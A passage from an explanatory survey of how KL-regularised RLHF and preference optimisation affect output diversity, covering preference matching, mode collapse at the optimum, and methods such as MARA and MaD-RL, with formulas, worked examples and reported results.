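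Even on matters of taste, sampling responses in proportion to people's preferences can satisfy fewer people than always giving the most popular response. Suppose each user wants one drink suggestion, and 70% want coffee while 30% want tea. A policy that always suggests coffee satisfies 70% of users. One that suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, but it gives tea drinkers what they want 30% of the time instead of never. A response that mentions both drinks might suit everyone better than either policy, and it wouldn't require a rule about proportions.

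*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a standard of this second kind, which compares a policy's usefulness with that of any policy no further from the reference model. Its upper bounds for training with a fixed limit on the KL divergence also hold when a penalty replaces the limit. But it proves that RLHF's shortfall can be unbounded under one way of sampling the comparisons.

Korbak and colleagues accept that in translation or summarisation it may be reasonable to care only about the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most likely output is often poor. Methods that draw several samples and choose among them can produce better outputs.

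Slocum and colleagues give evidence on both sides of this question. They imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both methods equal probability, the optimal policy uses coordinates 1.7% of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 16% chance of using them at least once, compared with 99% for a policy that uses them 40% of the time.

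They then trained Mistral-7B with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that weights entropy separately, and let it attempt each mathematics problem up to 128 times. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, the version with more entropy was 10% better after 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. So trying more varied approaches helped when the model had many attempts and its favoured approach tended to fail, but it was better to concentrate on that approach when it was usually right.

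Their experiments also test preference matching, because an entropy weight of 1 makes the policy proportional to people's preferences, except that the reference model still has a weakened influence. Increasing the entropy weight reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions without much loss of accuracy. On open-ended text, weights between the usual β and 1 gave the best results. Quality fell at higher weights, but the text never became mostly nonsense, whereas OPT-1.3B's did. The training method may explain the difference, since DPO, like SimPO, trains only on recorded responses.

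### Collapse at the optimum

Researchers have often noticed that RLHF makes a model's responses less varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies that found this despite a KL penalty. A natural suspicion is that something goes wrong in training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that a correctly solved objective often has this result. They start from the ratio between the optimal probabilities of two responses, in which Z(x) cancels:

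$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, a small β turns a small difference in score into a huge difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 makes the better response about $10^{43}$ times as likely. If the scores are equal, as they are for any two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under the reference model, so lowering β doesn't help the rarer answer.

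When both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response the policy prefers. In one simulation, a response with reward 0.75 had a reference log-probability of −4.05, and one with reward 1 had −5.95. Under the formula, the two responses should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.13. In training, the policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

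*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for $\pi^*$ to conclude that a KL-regularised policy cannot collapse, because every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the case of equal scores. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across many values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to output.

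The formula doesn't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, $\pi^*$ keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the optimal policy would be one-sided only if the original model was. Most runs favoured 1 but some favoured 2, so some must have settled on the number that should have stayed rarer under the formula. Sampling noise is a likely cause. When both answers earn the same reward, only the KL penalty restores the original ratio, and a weak penalty lets a chance excess of one number grow. The collapse in this experiment therefore seems to come partly from training, not only from the objective.

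Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of divergence affects diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues say that diversity depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, not on the direction of the KL divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that replacing the usual KL divergence is a neglected way to preserve diversity when a program checks the answers. The drink example gives some support to both claims. With an indifferent reference model, β = 0.1 and a 70% majority for coffee, the usual penalty leaves tea at 0.02%, while a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$ leaves it at 5.6%. But if coffee and tea had equal scores, both penalties would keep the reference model's proportions.

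### Giving all good answers the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the optimum is varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch it picks an anchor z, the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good response y gets

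$$\bar r(x,y)=r(x,z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{ref}(z\mid x)-\log\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels y's reference probability, so all good responses end up equally likely. The change to the reward can be very small. If 1 is nine times as likely as 2 under the reference model and β is 0.01, MARA adds 0.022 to the reward for 2.

With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions and scored the responses with a different reward model.

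| Method | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, opposite KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised the test reward and the variety of wording, but the variety of meaning stayed below the original model's. Some of the differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but they were no more varied in structure.

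MARA doesn't do preference matching. If coffee and tea both count as good, it gives each 50%, whether 51% or 70% of people prefer coffee. It therefore suits problems with several correct answers better than questions where the size of the majority matters. It also removes the reference model's constraint on high-reward responses, and adds the largest bonus to those that are least likely under the reference model. Some of these responses may score well only because the reward model is wrong. The chat experiment showed no sign of this problem, but it used only another reward model to judge quality on the creative questions.

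### Setting the proportions directly

Other methods set the target proportions directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, so rare outcomes get more, and aims for probabilities proportional to reward. If the reward were $e^{r(x,y)}$, that would be preference matching. The implementation has to treat the probability in the denominator as a fixed number. Otherwise the average of reward divided by probability is the sum of all the rewards, which doesn't depend on the policy, so it can't train the policy.

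*MaD-RL* (2026) sorts responses into categories and sets a target frequency for each. A response's reward is its category's target minus the category's current frequency. If the targets are 70% coffee and 30% tea, and the policy suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, coffee responses get −0.2 and tea responses get +0.2. Both rewards are zero when the frequencies match the targets. A developer can combine this reward with one for correctness, giving it 10% to 45% of the weight in the paper's settings, or apply it only to correct responses. Because the method counts categories, ten ways of recommending coffee share one target. The developer must supply the categories and targets, whereas preference matching takes its proportions from the comparisons.
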